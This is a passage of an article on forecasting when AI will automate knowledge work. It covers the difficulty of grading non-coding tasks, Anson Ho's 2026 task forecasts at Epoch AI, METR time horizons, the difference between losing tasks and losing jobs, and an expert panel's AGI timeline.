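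Grading is probably the bigger obstacle. Developers can run tests on programs and reward successes thousands of times a day, but they may need months to find out whether a new research direction works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) separates tasks that are easy and cheap to check from the rest, and sets apart those that need few new ideas. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect rapid progress on such tasks and much slower progress on research plans or articles.

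### One researcher's tasks and his job

In February 2026, Anson Ho made forecasts for his own work at Epoch AI. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result himself.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an interactive economic model | 10% | late 2027 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |

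Ho expected AI to manage the economic model before it could publish an article, even though the model would take someone who knew the paper several days and publishing takes him two hours. The reason is that METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a screen, so a five-hour horizon becomes 3 to 7.5 minutes. If that shorter horizon doubled twice a year, as Ho assumed, it would reach two hours between early and late 2028.

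He had no trend to extend for the article. He expected slow progress because good writing is hard to measure and earns AI developers less than coding does. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so total wages in software are roughly nine times as large.

Horizons on METR's software tasks have since grown faster than Ho assumed. He expected a 50% horizon of about a day by the end of 2026, and the reported figure for November is a work week. This is a reason to make his date for the economic model earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about his date for the article.

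Even if all three dates were right, Ho didn't expect to lose his job by 2029. He expected to shift to work that AI still did badly. For example, if a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expected AI to do large parts of his present work between 2027 and 2029, and the job itself to last a handful of years longer. In Krass's article, Neil Thompson of MIT similarly distinguishes losing tasks from losing jobs and warns about the "last mile" of getting AI into a workplace.

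The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an even longer gap between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050, 20 years after the same group's date for eight-hour software tasks.
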